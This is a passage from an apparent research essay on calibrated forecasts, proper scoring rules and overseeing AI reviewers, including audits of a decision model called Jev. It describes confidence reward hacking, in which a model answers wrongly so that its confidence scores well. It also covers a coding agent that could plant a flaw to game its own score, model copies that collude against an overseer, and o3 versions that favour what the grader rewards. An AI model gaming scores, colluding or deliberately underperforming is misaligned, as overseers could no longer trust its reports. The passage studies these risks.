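This result favours requiring only calibrated decisions. Decision calibration also guarantees a good action and an accurate forecast of its loss, and an overseer who always follows advice can't use payments to get more than that. If she also wants an honest probability that a change contains a backdoor, she needs a way to test that probability that doesn't depend on the advice.

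Competition between predictors may replace random actions. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more predictors receive scores that add up to zero, so a predictor doesn't benefit from steering the overseer towards an action that its rivals can predict just as easily. In equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the overseer chooses the best action. But two copies of a model might still cooperate if they share a goal outside the score.

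The overseer also has to decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) considers letting the expert choose the categories. Combining "meets target" with "exceeds target" may not affect any decision, but combining "minor failure" with "major failure" may. The overseer takes only one action, so she can't tell from its outcome whether the categories left out something important about the actions she didn't take.

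### Training a model to state its confidence

Language models usually learn to reason from a reward that, like most benchmark scores, gives them nothing for admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from its reward. The total is the same as the average over confidence targets with the weights 2(1 − t), so the model again does best by stating its confidence honestly. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is then

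p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model should also give its best answer.

The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs. The expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the Brier term, but accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training, and 0.21 with the Brier term.

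The calibration error of 0.03 is weak evidence that the model's stated confidence is informative. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting general overconfidence, and only about 0.025 came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

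The balance between the two parts of the reward also matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues describe "confidence reward hacking", in which a model deliberately gives a wrong answer so that its stated confidence will be accurate. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is 60% sure of its best answer would lose 0.24 on average by giving that answer and reporting 60% confidence, but would lose nothing by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

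They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy, split by difficulty, on the same type of questions that Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Expected reward for an honest answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
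| Brier penalty only | p² − p | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty gives an honest answer a negative expected reward whenever p is below 0.5, so the model should give up on those questions. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions. The larger penalty made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on a harder set. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid the problem, and accuracy under those rewards mostly stayed close to that of the model trained for correctness alone.

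This kind of hacking is possible because the model controls the event it is predicting. A coding agent that rates its own changes could insert an obvious flaw, report a probability of 1 that the code is flawed, and get a perfect Brier score. A reviewer that only rates other people's code can't do this.

### Audits of decision models

Companies now sell models whose main output is a probability. TypeSafe AI's Jev, launched in 2026, reads a description of a case and some questions with fixed answers, then returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Rafe and Das (2026) explain in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* that a program can act on the most likely answer if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise refer the case to a person or a stronger model. The company's documentation, quoted in *Calibrated Decisions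 at Scale* (2026), describes these probabilities as "optimized against outcomes".

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), an early test with 346,009 requests across 37 datasets, found that Jev's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated and useful for deciding which cases to leave to the model.

For *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) generated new cases from written rules because models may have seen many public datasets in training. Jev applied the rules better than the other decision models they tested, but it was underconfident on every question in their main calibration test. Rewording one rule changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When they removed the information needed to choose between two priority levels, Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 0.89. The calibration failures affected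 decisions as well as beliefs. When some errors were worse than others, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under Jev's probabilities could give worse results than taking its top answer.

Most audits compare probabilities with outcomes, but *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) uses questions whose exact probabilities follow from the information given. Jev's average error was 0.08 when it gave the probability that a statement was true, and 0.24 when it had to choose between "True" and "False" for the same statements. In one example, Jev gives "True" a probability of 0.632, which Porcedda's correction reduces to 0.40. If the loss is 100 for a wrong decision and 45 for referring the case, a program using the raw probability accepts the statement because it calculates an expected loss of 36.8. With the corrected probability, the expected loss from accepting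 is 60.

*Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev without using outcomes. For 160 cases with three possible labels, the researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and Jev's sums were off by an average of 0.064. Those of the open language model Qwen3.8-27B were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-word probabilities.

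Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label applied. Someone who used them as prices for three bets, each paying 1 if its label was right, would spend 1.14 on average and always get back 1. An overseer could run checks like this on blocked changes, whose outcomes she never sees. But these checks can't show that a reviewer is informative, because the constant reviewer could pass them too.

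A company can also mislead itself when it chooses a threshold. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, study programs with a guaranteed accuracy, such as 95%, on the cases they decide alone. A simple method takes the lowest threshold that reaches this target in a sample. This favours thresholds that reached it by luck, and accuracy fell short of the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts with the highest threshold and lowers it only while the sample gives strong statistical evidence that accuracy meets the target. It met the target in all 190 evaluations, but it too sometimes failed on newly collected cases.

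Calibration also doesn't transfer reliably to new kinds of cases. When Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold using English requests, it achieved the intended 95% accuracy in only eight of 51 other locales. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on specialist exam questions but overconfident on patient descriptions, though there were only 52 of these. The favourable and unfavourable audits are therefore compatible. Training can produce good calibration on many tasks, but a buyer still has to check it on her own cases and wording.

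### Which requirement is easier to satisfy emptily?

Decision calibration is the easier test to pass. For a yes-or-no event, every calibrated reviewer passes it, and so do some reviewers with wrong probabilities.

But decision calibration is also meant to provide less. Even the constant reviewer gives the overseer correct loss forecasts, which are a large part of what she wanted from it. People who require calibrated beliefs usually also want to learn what the model knows about each case, which the constant reviewer doesn't reveal. So calibrated beliefs are the easier requirement to satisfy without achieving its purpose, at least when calibration error is the only test.

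A strictly proper score makes it much harder to meet the requirement with uninformative reports. The reviewer whose activations separate a risky group from a safe one worsens its average Brier score by about 0.031 if it reports 0.10 for both. If its only goal is a better score and it can't influence the outcomes, it has an incentive to report different probabilities for the two groups.

However, the score rewards predicting what the record will show, which may differ from the truth. If audits find only one flaw in ten, the report that scores best for a change with a 60% chance of being flawed is 0.06. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training increasingly favoured what they believed their grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted. A reviewer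 with that tendency would have reason to report 0.06, and it would pass tests of calibration, decision calibration and outcome indistinguishability that used the same audits.
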